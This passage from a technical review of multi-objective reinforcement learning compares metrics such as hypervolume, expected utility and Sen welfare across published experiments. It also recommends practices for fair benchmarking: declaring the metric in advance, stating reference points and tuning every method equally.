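| Metric | Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
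|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | GPI-LS | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – | – | – |
| | PCN | **0.89** | **0.93** | **0.83** | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | LCN | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 | **0.71** | **0.67** | **0.55** | **0.60** | **0.29** | **0.46** |
| Sen welfare | GPI-LS | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |
| | PCN | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
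| | LCN | **0.93** | **0.91** | **0.86** | **0.91** | **0.87** | **0.79** | **0.77** | **0.62** | **0.81** |

LCN has the highest Sen welfare throughout, as its design would suggest. It also has a higher hypervolume than PCN with five or more groups and a higher expected utility with seven or more. Its hypervolume lead is clear from seven groups on but uncertain with five and six, where the gaps of 0.08 and 0.11 are close to the reported spreads of 0.06 to 0.08.

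The scores do not change smoothly from column to column. LCN's hypervolume, for instance, rises from 0.54 with four groups to 0.71 with five. The boundaries between groups change with each column, so each column is a new problem rather than the previous one with an objective added.

### Is a smaller target easier to learn?

Michailidis and colleagues explain LCN's lead by the size of the set each method has to learn. The Pareto front can grow very quickly, and a network then has to learn many different behaviours from few examples. They describe a problem with two objectives and N yes-or-no decisions, in which the possible returns are (x, 2^N − 1 − x) for every whole number x from 0 to 2^N − 1. No return dominates another, so ten decisions give 1,024 points on the Pareto front. All the returns have the same total, so the most equal ones Lorenz-dominate the rest, and only (511, 512) and (512,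 511) remain on the Lorenz front.

Lorenz fronts can also grow exponentially in theory, but in Xi'an LCN returned fewer than ten policies for every number of groups tested. PCN returned fewer than ten with up to three groups and more than sixty with ten groups.

The limit on stored runs may have made this growth especially harmful for PCN. The researchers considered limits of only 50 and 100 runs. If most of the stored runs are on the front, their distance to the nearest target is zero, and the filter can rank them only by how crowded they are, so it does little to guide PCN towards better lines. LCN has few targets, so its filter can still distinguish between most runs.

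The LCN variants complicate this explanation. LCN-Redist's sets stayed small up to six groups but then grew almost as large as PCN's. With more than five groups, it still had the highest expected utility of the three LCN versions. LCN-Mean's sets were as small as LCN's, but with eight groups its hypervolume was only 0.12, compared with 0.60 for LCN and 0.07 for PCN. The final set's size is therefore a poor guide to its quality. The filter's selection criterion seems to matter more, and LCN-Redist's filter always favours a high total shared equally, however many policies it keeps.

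### Hypervolume itself rewards equality

LCN also leads because hypervolume favours equal returns more strongly as the number of objectives grows. Suppose one line satisfies 5% of every group's demand, while another satisfies 8% for half of the groups and 2% for the rest, so both have the same total. With the reference point at zero, the equal line has 1.6 times the hypervolume of the other with two groups and 9.3 times with ten. A line that leaves any group with nothing has a hypervolume of zero.

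This can't explain the lead in expected utility, because a user with a linear utility function doesn't value equality for its own sake. It may explain why LCN overtook PCN at a smaller number of groups on hypervolume than on expected utility.

LCN's lines also seem to have served more demand in total, rather than giving up some of the total for equality. Dividing the reported Sen welfare by one minus the reported Gini coefficient gives a rough estimate of the total. By this estimate, LCN's lines satisfied about 2% more demand than PCN's with two groups, 20% more with five and 45% more with ten. Specialised lines that nobody has to choose may lower PCN's average, but PCN also scored lower on hypervolume and expected utility, which ignore such lines when better ones are available.

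The drop in PCN's hypervolume to 0.00 is less dramatic than it looks. A score that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, so LCN's 0.46 is at least 92 times as high. With ten objectives, a single policy that is 57% better for every group would produce a ratio of that size.

### Short training and tuning

All these results come from only 30,000 steps of training, so they don't show which method would do better eventually. With more steps or room for more stored runs, PCN might catch up with LCN, and could in principle overtake it on both hypervolume and expected utility.

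The limit hurt GPI-LS most. Michailidis and colleagues note that its original experiments on larger problems ran for more than 200,000 steps. Equal training time is a reasonable rule if the user's main constraint is time, but GPI-LS's low scores are weak evidence of how well it would do with the training it was designed for.

Tuning may have added to this handicap. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate with a search of 100 runs. The options they list allow 64 combinations each for PCN and LCN but 2,016 for GPI-LS, so the search could try every combination for PCN and LCN but at most 5% of those for GPI-LS. This doesn't affect the comparison between PCN and LCN, which had the same options. But the paper doesn't state which metric the search maximised, and that choice could have favoured either of them.

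Normalisation is a less likely explanation. If the researchers divided all scores in a column by the same number, the order of the methods stayed the same. But normalisation makes the columns hard to compare with each other, so PCN's fall from 0.89 to 0.00 is relative to the reference value for each problem, whatever that was, and not a loss in absolute terms.

### Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, hypervolume stops being useful for comparing these methods when there are many groups. GPI-LS already scores 0.00 with five groups. PCN's score rounds to 0.00 with six or more and LCN-Mean's with eight or more, so the published figures can't separate PCN from LCN-Mean when there are at least eight groups.

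The short lines are a likely reason. With ten groups, PCN's lines have a Gini coefficient of 0.74, which is as unequal as if fewer than three groups shared all the benefit equally. Some groups probably get nothing, and a line that gives any group nothing adds no hypervolume if the reference point is at zero.

Sen welfare still distinguishes the methods, because a group that receives nothing lowers it without making it zero. LCN scores higher than PCN for every number of groups, by 0.93 to 0.82 with two and by 0.62 to 0.22 with ten. Its lead is unclear only with four groups, where LCN scores 0.45, PCN 0.42 and GPI-LS 0.47, and the differences are smaller than LCN's reported spread of 0.07. LCN-Mean scores 0.90 on the same problem, so plain LCN missed much better lines.

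### A problem small enough to solve

The pattern is different on Deep Sea Treasure, a small submarine problem that Michailidis and colleagues used as a basic check that their method worked. They tested only the basic version of LCN on it because one of the objectives is a quantity to minimize.

| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 22,622.8 ± 55.4 | **53.86 ± 0.02** |
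| PCN | **22,845.4 ± 9.6** | 53.82 ± 0.02 |
| LCN | 22,838.0 ± 0.0 | 53.76 ± 0.03 |

GPI-LS is last on hypervolume and first on expected utility. The margins are small, with its hypervolume 1% below PCN's and its expected utility less than 0.1% above. But this is the order we would expect from methods that have nearly solved the problem. GPI-LS trains for users with linear utility functions, and expected utility is an average over those users. PCN also searches for compromises in the concave parts of the front, which raise hypervolume but not expected utility.

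A method's goal predicts its ranking best when the method trains long enough to reach that goal. In Xi'an, the ranking depended more on how much each method had learned than on its goal. GPI-LS had a far lower hypervolume there than PCN and LCN, and Michailidis and colleagues report that it did much worse overall.

### The metrics separate again within LCN

The three versions of LCN share most of their design, but different versions do best on different metrics. With many groups, LCN-Redist has the highest expected utility and LCN-Mean the lowest, but LCN-Mean has higher Sen welfare than LCN-Redist. With ten groups in Xi'an, for example, Sen welfare is 0.81 for LCN, 0.80 for LCN-Mean and 0.56 for LCN-Redist.

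The version with a perfectly equal target produces the least equal lines. This can happen because there may be no real line close to that target, and many very different lines can be about equally far from it. Michailidis and colleagues observe that LCN-Redist's filter keeps more varied runs as the number of groups grows. That variety helps users who want different things but lowers the average welfare of the set.

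They recommend LCN-Redist to decision-makers who want many trade-offs to choose from. For strict fairness, they recommend plain LCN when there are few groups and LCN-Mean when there are many. The welfare scores only partly support the advice to use LCN-Mean for many groups. In Amsterdam, LCN-Mean beats plain LCN with both nine and ten groups, but in Xi'an it wins with nine groups and ties with ten.

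Raising the fairness parameter λ, which relaxes the criterion, increased hypervolume but lowered Sen welfare. This limits the explanation based on small targets, because if a narrower target always led to a better set, relaxing the criterion should have lowered hypervolume. Instead, the wider range of lines more than made up for any extra difficulty in learning them. Narrowing the target seems to help only when the available training is not enough to learn the broader one.

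### Training on hypervolume directly

Researchers who want a high hypervolume can make it part of the training. *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) was an early attempt to do this in reinforcement learning. Its agent estimates the future return on each objective for every action. During a run, it keeps a list of the estimates for the actions it has already chosen. It picks the action whose estimates would add most to the hypervolume of that list, except on one step in ten, when it acts at random.

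They compared this method, HB-MORL, with two methods that use weights. One maximises a weighted sum, and the other, the Chebyshev method, minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. The table shows the results for Deep Sea Treasure, which has ten policies on its front, and for Mountain Car, a driving problem with three objectives. A lower inverted generational distance is better.

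| Problem | Metric | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | HB-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 762 | 959 | **1,040** |
| | Inverted generational distance | 0.128 | **0.034** | 0.037 |
| | Policies found | 2 | **8** | 5 |
| Mountain Car | Hypervolume (millions) | 15.7 | 23.0 | **24.0** |
| | Inverted generational distance | 0.012 | 0.010 | **0.005** |
| | Policies found | 15 | **38** | 37 |

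HB-MORL leads on hypervolume in both problems. On Mountain Car it also comes closest to the true front, but on Deep Sea Treasure the Chebyshev method comes slightly closer and finds more policies. Van Moffaert and colleagues explain that HB-MORL found good policies more consistently, although its policies were less spread out. (They give the Chebyshev method's hypervolume on Deep Sea Treasure as 938 in another table, which doesn't change the order.)

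Even HB-MORL's lead on hypervolume depends on how the Chebyshev method's weights are chosen. When the researchers tested the Chebyshev method separately with each of 11 pairs of weights, it beat HB-MORL's hypervolume of 1,130 with five of them, reaching up to 1,145. With the worst pair, the Chebyshev method scored only 24, so HB-MORL has the advantage of not requiring anyone to find good weights first.

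HB-MORL doesn't win everywhere, partly because it doesn't maximise the hypervolume that the researchers used to judge it. It computes the hypervolume of estimates from different moments of one run, while the evaluation uses the final returns of a whole set of policies. The reference points also differ. On Mountain Car, for example, the agent used (−10, −10, −10) during training, but the researchers used (−350, −250, −500) to evaluate it.

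On Deep Sea Treasure, the weighted-sum method found only the two ends of the front, the smallest treasure and the largest. Its hypervolume is 27% below HB-MORL's. But its results suggest that users with linear utility functions would only ever choose one of these two policies. If so, no method could give them a higher expected utility, and a large lead in hypervolume from training on that metric may not benefit them at all.

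### Hypervolume for language models

HaM, the method introduced in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to optimising the hypervolume of a whole set. It trains five versions of a language model together. The versions share most of the network and differ mainly in the last layer, so storing five takes little more space than storing one.

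HaM uses prompts and responses that other models have scored on each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A version does well on an objective if it assigns high probability to the responses that score highly on that objective. This gives each version a value vector, and HaM adjusts all five versions to maximise the joint hypervolume of their vectors. Hypervolume counts overlapping regions only once, so maximising it pushes the versions apart as well as improving each of them.

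Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with two methods that rely on weights. RiC puts the desired rewards in the model's prompt, and SCA trains a separate model on each weighted sum. They tested four combinations of objectives on each of three models, for 12 comparisons. HaM's front dominated RiC's in eight of them, SCA's in eight, and both in six. In the others, the fronts crossed.

The comparison relies on dominance and doesn't report hypervolume or expected utility. If one set of policies dominates another, that is stronger evidence than a lead on either metric. But the researchers sorted 200 prompts into clusters, and each point on these fronts shows one version's average rewards on one cluster, not a policy's rewards across all the prompts. A point can therefore lie far out because its prompts are easy, and the best points may come from different versions on different clusters. A user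 who has to pick one version for all prompts might not see the same advantage.

HaM's results are consistent with its policies being better overall, which would explain why it does well on several metrics. The results can't show how much of HaM's advantage is due to hypervolume, because HaM also trains all its policies jointly, unlike the methods it was compared with.

### A single welfare policy among sets

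The LEMUR experiments of Adikari and colleagues include the opposite case, in which a method optimises welfare but is judged by what a set of policies offers different users. LEMUR learns one objective from each teacher and trains six policies with different trade-offs between the teachers. FPbRL, one of the methods compared with LEMUR, optimises welfare by training a single policy to maximise a generalised Gini function, which gives more weight to the teacher who is worse off.

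Unlike LCN, FPbRL did not win on a metric it was not designed for. For each teacher, the researchers recorded the best return that any policy in the set achieved. FPbRL earned reasonable returns when a simulated robot arm had to close a drawer, but it never completed the task, and it made no progress on the other three problems.

The comparison itself partly explains the result, because LEMUR can give each teacher a different policy, while FPbRL has to serve both with the same one. This fairly tests how much choice each method offers, but not whether FPbRL finds a good compromise.

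The welfare objective probably wasn't the main reason FPbRL did worse. When Adikari and colleagues trained LEMUR's policies on a generalised Gini function, both teachers got about the same returns on the half-cheetah robot as with weighted sums. FPbRL also learns the teachers' rewards differently, which may matter more. The teachers in this test disagreed only mildly, with one weighting the two underlying objectives 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6, so a single compromise could serve both well.

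LEMUR did win on welfare, a metric it was not designed for. On the same robot, its hypervolume was almost the same as that of PbMORL, another method with six policies (48.6 million against 49.0 million). But the best compromise in LEMUR's set had a welfare score of 4,886, compared with 3,313 for PbMORL. This difference is well beyond the variation between runs. Adikari and colleagues attribute PbMORL's weaker returns to the way it pools all feedback as if it came from one teacher, which blurs the conflicting preferences.

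Two sets can have the same hypervolume but differ in welfare, because good extremes can offset a poor compromise in the hypervolume. For the dam, the sets {(6, 6)} and {(10, 2), (2, 10)} both have a hypervolume of 36, measured from (0, 0). With the welfare weights that Adikari and colleagues use, two thirds on the worse-off side and one third on the other, the first set scores 6 and the second 4.7.

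## What makes a comparison of multi-objective agents fair?

In a fair comparison, researchers train and test all methods under the same conditions. They choose the scoring metric based on what they know about the people who will use the policies.

| What researchers know | Suitable metric | Settings to state |
|---|---|---|
| Users trade objectives at fixed rates | Expected utility with linear utility functions | Units and distribution of weights |
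| Users prefer more of each objective to less | Set dominance, then hypervolume | Reference points |
| Objectives are the returns of groups with equal claims | Welfare index | Version of the index, rule for combining policies, order of averaging |

If users set weights and accept whatever the network does, researchers should use returned-policy utility, as in the first row. For the dam, the metrics in the three rows rank A, C and B first, respectively, with hypervolume measured from (0, 0). Researchers should therefore choose the row before they see the scores.

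Many test problems have no users, so nobody has a practical basis for deciding how to weigh objectives such as a simulated cheetah's speed and energy use. For this reason, *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a form of hypervolume as its main metric. This choice is a convention, and papers should disclose when they adopt one.

### Checking dominance first

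Set dominance is the first thing to check because it holds for any reference point or prior. The check also takes little computation. In the Nile experiments with four objectives, the smallest set averaged 9 policies and the largest averaged 327. For two sets of those sizes, checking whether one covers the other takes at most 9 × 327 × 4 = 11,772 comparisons between two numbers.

Training is random, so researchers should repeat the check across different runs. With five runs of each method, there are 25 pairs of sets, and a paper can report the number of pairs in which each method's set dominates the other's. Pooling a method's five runs into one large set would be a mistake, because no user gets the policies from all five.

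Dominance will probably leave most pairs unranked. A metric then has to settle the comparison, and its settings start to matter.

### Publishing the settings and the value vectors

Hypervolumes from different papers are often impossible to compare because the papers use different reference points. *Reference point specification in hypervolume calculation for fair comparison and efficient search* (Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, 2017) lists four choices of reference point for the same family of test problems. The objectives are minimized, the nadir point is 0.5 on each, and the reference points are 0.505, 0.55, 0.7 and 1. With ten objectives, the box between zero and the reference point at 1 has more than 900 times the volume of the box for 0.505.

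*One Policy, Many Styles* shows that a full description of the evaluation can be short. It gives the distribution of the 50 weight vectors, the range to which it rescales returns, the reference point (the origin of that range) and the 200,000 random points used to estimate hypervolume. With that many points, a hypervolume of 0.3 has a typical error of 0.001.

Papers should also state whether they discount returns, meaning that later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1,000 without discounting, but only to about 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. With three objectives, a tenfold difference in each can change a hypervolume measured from zero by a factor of about 1,000.

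The comparison also depends on how we average the runs. In *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the method GPI-LS scores 0.12 on a Super Mario game if we take the mean of all results, but 0.07 if we drop the top and bottom quarters first.

The most useful data to publish are the value vectors and the weights that produced them, because readers can then compute any metric with any settings. For 50 policies, five objectives and three training runs, this is a very small file of 750 numbers plus the weights. If users care about single runs of a policy, researchers also need to publish the returns from those runs.

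### Showing where the ranking changes

Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2022), in *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, built four sets of 66 solutions on a flat, triangular front with three objectives. They compared the sets at 1,001 reference points, from the nadir point at (1, 1, 1) out to (10, 10, 10). Lower objective values are better in this example, so reference points with larger coordinates are further from the front.

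| Reference point, each coordinate | Set with the highest hypervolume |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.05 | Interior of the front only |
| 1.06 to 1.29 | Evenly spread |
| 1.30 to 6.08 | Mostly on the boundary |
| 6.09 to 10 | On the boundary only |

The evenly spread set, which most people would pick by eye, wins only in a narrow range of reference points. If we rotate the triangle, the evenly spread set wins at every reference point tested. Many standard test problems have the rotated shape, which may be why researchers have underestimated the issue.

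Ishibuchi and colleagues suggest using more than one reference point, such as 1.2 and 2, and adding another metric if the results differ. In their example, these two points give different winners. It would be even better to report the reference points at which the ranking changes. For the dam, the leader changes from B to C at (3, 3) and from C to A at (−7.25, −7.25). A reader who knows the regulator's minimum levels can then look up the relevant result.

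A comparison can also report how wide a prior must be for the ranking to change. For the dam, A overtakes C in expected utility once the weights are spread evenly over a range wider than 0.3 to 0.7. Reporting this threshold is more informative than giving a single score for an arbitrary range.

### Sets of different sizes

Adding a policy never lowers hypervolume or best-choice utility, because users can ignore it. Methods that return more policies therefore have an advantage on both metrics.

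The dam shows how large this advantage can be. Every policy in B and C has scores that add up to 12. A method that returns n such policies can reach a hypervolume of at most 72 × n/(n + 1), measured from (0, 0). That is 36 for one policy, 48 for two, 60 for five and 66 for eleven. B and C both reach the maximum for their size, so C's lead comes entirely from having a second policy.

That lead benefits the operator only if they can store both policies and switch between them. Researchers can report the best score available with one policy, with two, and so on. With one policy, the hypervolumes are 36 for B, 32 for C and 10 for A. With two, they are 48 for C, 36 for B and 19 for A.

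Ishibuchi and colleagues tested this approach on a problem with five objectives. They ran four evolutionary algorithms with populations of 210, 1,001 and 5,985 solutions. MOEA/D-Tch had the highest hypervolume with the largest population, but comparing its 5,985 solutions with another algorithm's 210 would be unfair. They therefore selected 210 solutions from each final population, each time adding the one that increased the hypervolume most. MOEA/D-Tch still came first, and its score hardly fell. Even 100 solutions kept almost all of the hypervolume, so the large set's advantage came from the quality of its solutions rather than their number.

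Another option is to fix the size of each solution set from the start. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), which uses generative models to search for good designs, makes every method return exactly 256 solutions.

For a preference-conditioned policy, the size of the set is the number of preference weights that researchers try. Testing one network with 50 weights and another with 500 would favour the second on hypervolume and best-choice utility, so researchers should test all networks with the same list of weights.

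### When the best estimate is a lucky one

Errors in the value vectors also favour large sets. The earlier example with ten copies of (6, 6) showed this for expected utility, and the same happens with hypervolume. Suppose a method again returns several copies of this policy, and the estimate for each objective is 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. The table shows the average scores that researchers would compute from these estimates.

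| Copies of (6, 6) | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Best-choice utility, uniform linear users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 41.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

The set's true scores are 36 and 6, however many copies it contains. A single estimate is right on average, but with ten copies there is a 94% chance that at least one is estimated at (7, 7). Both metrics are then calculated as if the set contained a policy with those values, so the ten copies appear about as good as C, whose true scores are 48 and 7.

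The separate evaluation that Hayes and colleagues recommend removes any systematic error in the method's own estimates. But if the new estimates are also noisy and researchers again take the best of them, the scores will still be too high.

For expected utility, researchers can avoid this by using the first half of the test runs to find each user's preferred policy and the second half to score it. In the example, every user picks a copy of (6, 6), and the average score on the second half is 6.

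Choosing policies and scoring them are harder to separate with hypervolume, so the simplest remedy is more test runs. If averaging five episodes gives an error of 1, averaging 500 reduces it to about 0.1, and the hypervolume of the ten copies falls to 37.2. For policies whose value researchers must estimate from old data, *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* instead puts deliberately cautious estimates into the hypervolume formula, and shows that this works better for choosing policies than ordinary estimates do.

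Each method also has to get the same number of attempts. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* compares multi-objective methods with SAC, a method trained on a single reward. For each multi-objective method, the researchers sampled many value vectors and took the one with the highest single reward. They gave SAC the same number of test runs and also took its best. Otherwise, the multi-objective methods would have had more chances to get a high reward by luck.

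### Training time

Some methods improve quickly and then stall, while others start slowly. Ishibuchi and colleagues compared three versions of MOEA/D on a difficult problem with seven objectives. The weighted-sum version had the highest hypervolume before the 20th generation and the lowest after the 50th. It reached the front first but kept fewer and fewer different solutions. With ten objectives, all three versions had zero hypervolume for the first 1,000 generations, and after 5,000 the weighted-sum version was far ahead.

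No single stopping point is fair to every method, so they recommend reporting results for at least two or three. In reinforcement learning, plotting each metric throughout training does this and takes little extra effort. The plot would also show whether a lead such as LCN's in Xi'an, after only 30,000 steps, was still growing when training ended.

If agents are compared on equal training budgets, those budgets should include any pretraining. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with PD-MORL, which normally relies on a pretrained component. The paper removes this component because it needs a lot of additional data, which could bias the comparison. But removing it also makes PD-MORL weaker than its designers intended. Keeping the component and counting its data towards the training budget would have been fairer to both methods.

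### Tuning on a metric

Learning methods have many settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows how much they can matter by tuning 15 of them for a method called Envelope on Minecart. An automatic search tried 37 combinations in 48 hours, training each with three random seeds for 100,000 steps, and selected the one with the highest average hypervolume.

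They then trained the chosen version for 400,000 steps with ten new seeds. New seeds are necessary because the best of 37 noisy results is probably a lucky one. With its default settings, Envelope hardly improved during training. The tuned version did far better and almost matched GPI-PD, a more recent method.

The researchers did not tune GPI-PD, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would require it. The tuning search used 11.1 million training steps, about 28 times as many as one final run. Researchers who put this much effort into tuning only their own method could easily mistake the benefit of tuning for a better algorithm.

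Tuning on hypervolume could also select settings that do well on hypervolume at the expense of other metrics. Suppose two identical methods return A with one setting and C with another. Tuning the first method on hypervolume yields C, and tuning the second on expected utility yields A. The first method then leads on hypervolume by 48 to 19 only because the two were tuned on different metrics.

The Envelope study does not show this effect, because the tuned version improved on every metric, including expected utility. The default settings were probably so poor that tuning on any sensible metric would have improved them. To measure the bias, researchers would have to tune the same method again on expected utility and compare the two versions. The bias could well occur in Minecart, because the search used a reference point of −200 for fuel, and with that value saving fuel hardly affects hypervolume.

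Later papers have not settled on a common practice. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* searched only near settings that had already worked in MORL-Baselines, because most of its experiments took one to two days each. This keeps the search manageable, but it favours methods whose existing settings suit the new problems. The transport-planning study did not state which metric its search maximised.

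A reasonable rule is to give each method the same computing time for tuning, tune all of them on the metric used for the final comparison, and report results only from seeds not used in tuning. If tuning the competing methods isn't feasible, a paper should also report results for its own method with untuned settings.

### What the standard software fixes

In *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Alegre and colleagues introduced two libraries that now provide many of the field's test problems and methods. One of them, MO-Gymnasium, contains more than 20 test problems. Each has a version number, which the maintainers raise whenever a change might affect results. The library also provides the true Pareto front for problems where it is known.

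MORL-Baselines contains more than ten learning methods, as well as functions for the usual metrics. Felten and colleagues also published training results and all hyperparameters so that others can compare new methods without retraining the old ones. The table lists what the MORL-Baselines documentation specifies for evaluation, including the plan for the project's own tests, given in *Performance assessments*.

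| Choice | Default or recommendation |
|---|---|
| Utility function | Weighted sum |
| Weights for expected utility | 50, equally spaced |
| Test episodes per policy | 5 |
| Returns | Discounted |
| Training runs | 10 |
| Reference point for hypervolume | None, the researcher must supply it |
| Maximum utility loss | Only with a reference front |
| Sparsity | "Do not use" |

Two papers that use the same library can still report incomparable hypervolumes. Their expected utilities are more likely to be comparable, but only because both assume that users have linear utility functions with evenly spread weights.

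Some defaults suit small problems better than large ones. Fifty weight vectors are plenty for two objectives. With nine objectives, a regular grid of 45 weight vectors represents only users who care about one objective or about two equally. Other ways of spacing the weights avoid this pattern, but 50 weight vectors are still very few for nine objectives. Five test episodes may also be too few if returns vary a lot between episodes, as the example with ten copies shows.

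### A benchmark with changing environments

Comparing methods is harder still if each has to work in several environments. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2025) introduced a benchmark for this with six groups of environments, including a lunar lander, three simulated robots and a Super Mario game. The environment changes after every training episode. The robots, for example, get different body weights or a more slippery floor. The researchers tested eight methods on a fixed list of environments, with five training runs each.

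Averaging raw hypervolume across environments would give the most weight to those with large returns. On the half-cheetah, GPI-LS had a hypervolume of about 140,000 in the standard environment and 57,000 in the hardest. The benchmark therefore compares each method with the best known front for the same environment. When the true front is unknown, the researchers pool the best results of agents trained only in that environment.

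The *normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio* (NHGR) rescales each objective so that the lowest score on the best known front becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then divides a method's hypervolume, measured from zero, by that of the front. The *expected utility generalisation ratio* (EUGR) divides the method's expected utility by the front's, without rescaling. Both ratios equal 1 for a method that matches the front.

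According to the paper, normalisation removes the dependence on an arbitrary reference point. It does so by always placing the point at the nadir, and this choice also affects the results. For the dam, rescaling moves the specialists in A to (1, 0) and (0, 1), where they cover no area.

| Ratio to the full dam front | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHGR | 0 | 0.68 | **0.89** |
| EUGR | **0.99** | 0.77 | 0.90 |

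A gets the lowest possible score on one ratio and an almost perfect score on the other, so the ratios can conflict as strongly as the underlying metrics.

The metrics mostly agree in the published results. The table lists the best method on each metric and its ratios. MORL/D trains a population of policies with different weights, and MORL/D+PSA also adjusts those weights during training.

| Environments | Hypervolume | Expected utility | NHGR | EUGR |
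|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | GPI-LS | GPI-LS | GPI-LS, 0.66 | GPI-LS, 0.50 |
| Hopper | MORL/D+PSA | MORL/D+PSA | MORL/D+PSA, 0.54 | MORL/D+PSA, 0.80 |
| Half-cheetah | MORL/D+PSA | MORL/D+PSA | MORL/D+PSA, 0.29 | MORL/D+PSA, 0.20 |
| Humanoid | CAPQL | MORL/D | MORL/D, 0.44 | MORL/D, 0.56 |
| Super Mario | Envelope | Envelope | GPI-LS, 0.12 | Envelope and GPI-LS, 0.47 |
| Lava grid | MORL/D | MORL/D | MORL/D, 0.37 | MORL/D, 0.06 |

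The same method wins on all four metrics in four of the six groups. In the other two, the differences are small compared with the reported spreads. On the humanoid, for instance, CAPQL leads MORL/D in hypervolume by 5.14 to 4.86, with spreads of 0.79 and 1.08. The benchmark's conclusion that the two MORL/D versions are the most consistent methods doesn't depend on which ratio we use.

NHGR and EUGR differ more in how far they place the methods from the best known front. For Super Mario, the best NHGR is 0.12 and the best EUGR is 0.47. Part of this gap comes from having three objectives, because a policy that reaches 47% of the best score on each has only about 10% of the hypervolume. A low NHGR can therefore make a method look worse than users would find it.

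EUGR, like a percentage gain in expected utility, depends on where zero lies. If every dam score were 5 points lower, B's ratio would fall from 0.77 to 0.36. Negative utilities cause worse problems. If a method has a utility of −2 and the front has −1, the ratio is 2, which wrongly suggests that the method is better than the front. Several methods in the benchmark have negative utilities and a reported EUGR of exactly 0.00, so the benchmark probably replaces negative values with zero, which would hide any differences between these methods.

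### One headline metric or several?

A single headline metric makes results comparable across papers and limits selective reporting. If a new method were exactly as good as its rival and the errors in three metrics were independent, the new method would have a seven in eight chance of leading on at least one of them. Metrics computed from the same runs are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but still more than one half. Every extra reference point or prior gives the researcher another chance to find a favourable result.

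The argument for reporting several metrics is that each fails to capture something. Ishibuchi and colleagues summarise a comparison of eight evolutionary algorithms on 16 altered versions of standard problems. By hypervolume, NSGA-III was best on five problems and NSGA-II on three. By inverted generational distance, NSGA-III was best on two and NSGA-II on eleven. If a paper had reported only one of these metrics, the algorithm it recommended would have depended on which one it used.

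The choice of problems mattered even more. MOEA/DD had the highest hypervolume on 12 of the 16 original problems and on none of the altered ones. A researcher who has committed to a metric can still choose problems that give a favourable result.

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports four metrics without prescribing one. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* names two primary metrics. This approach works only if researchers also say in advance what they will conclude if the two disagree. Otherwise they can emphasise whichever metric supports their method.

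The better compromise is to declare one primary metric before the final runs, along with its reference point or prior, the test problems and the stopping points, and to report the other metrics as checks. The paper uses the primary metric to choose the best method. If another metric reverses the order, the paper reports this next to the main result and explains which users it affects. For the dam, a team that expects users with linear utility functions would declare expected utility as the primary metric and name A as the best set. It would add that anyone who judges a policy by the lower of its two scores gets 1 from A and 6 from B.

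A declaration is hard to enforce, because researchers can run trials privately before they make it. The maintainers of a shared benchmark, however, can fix the metric and its settings before anyone submits a result. Researchers may then tune for that metric, including its flaws. Requiring every submission to include its value vectors would reduce this risk, because the maintainers could rescore old results if they later found a better metric.
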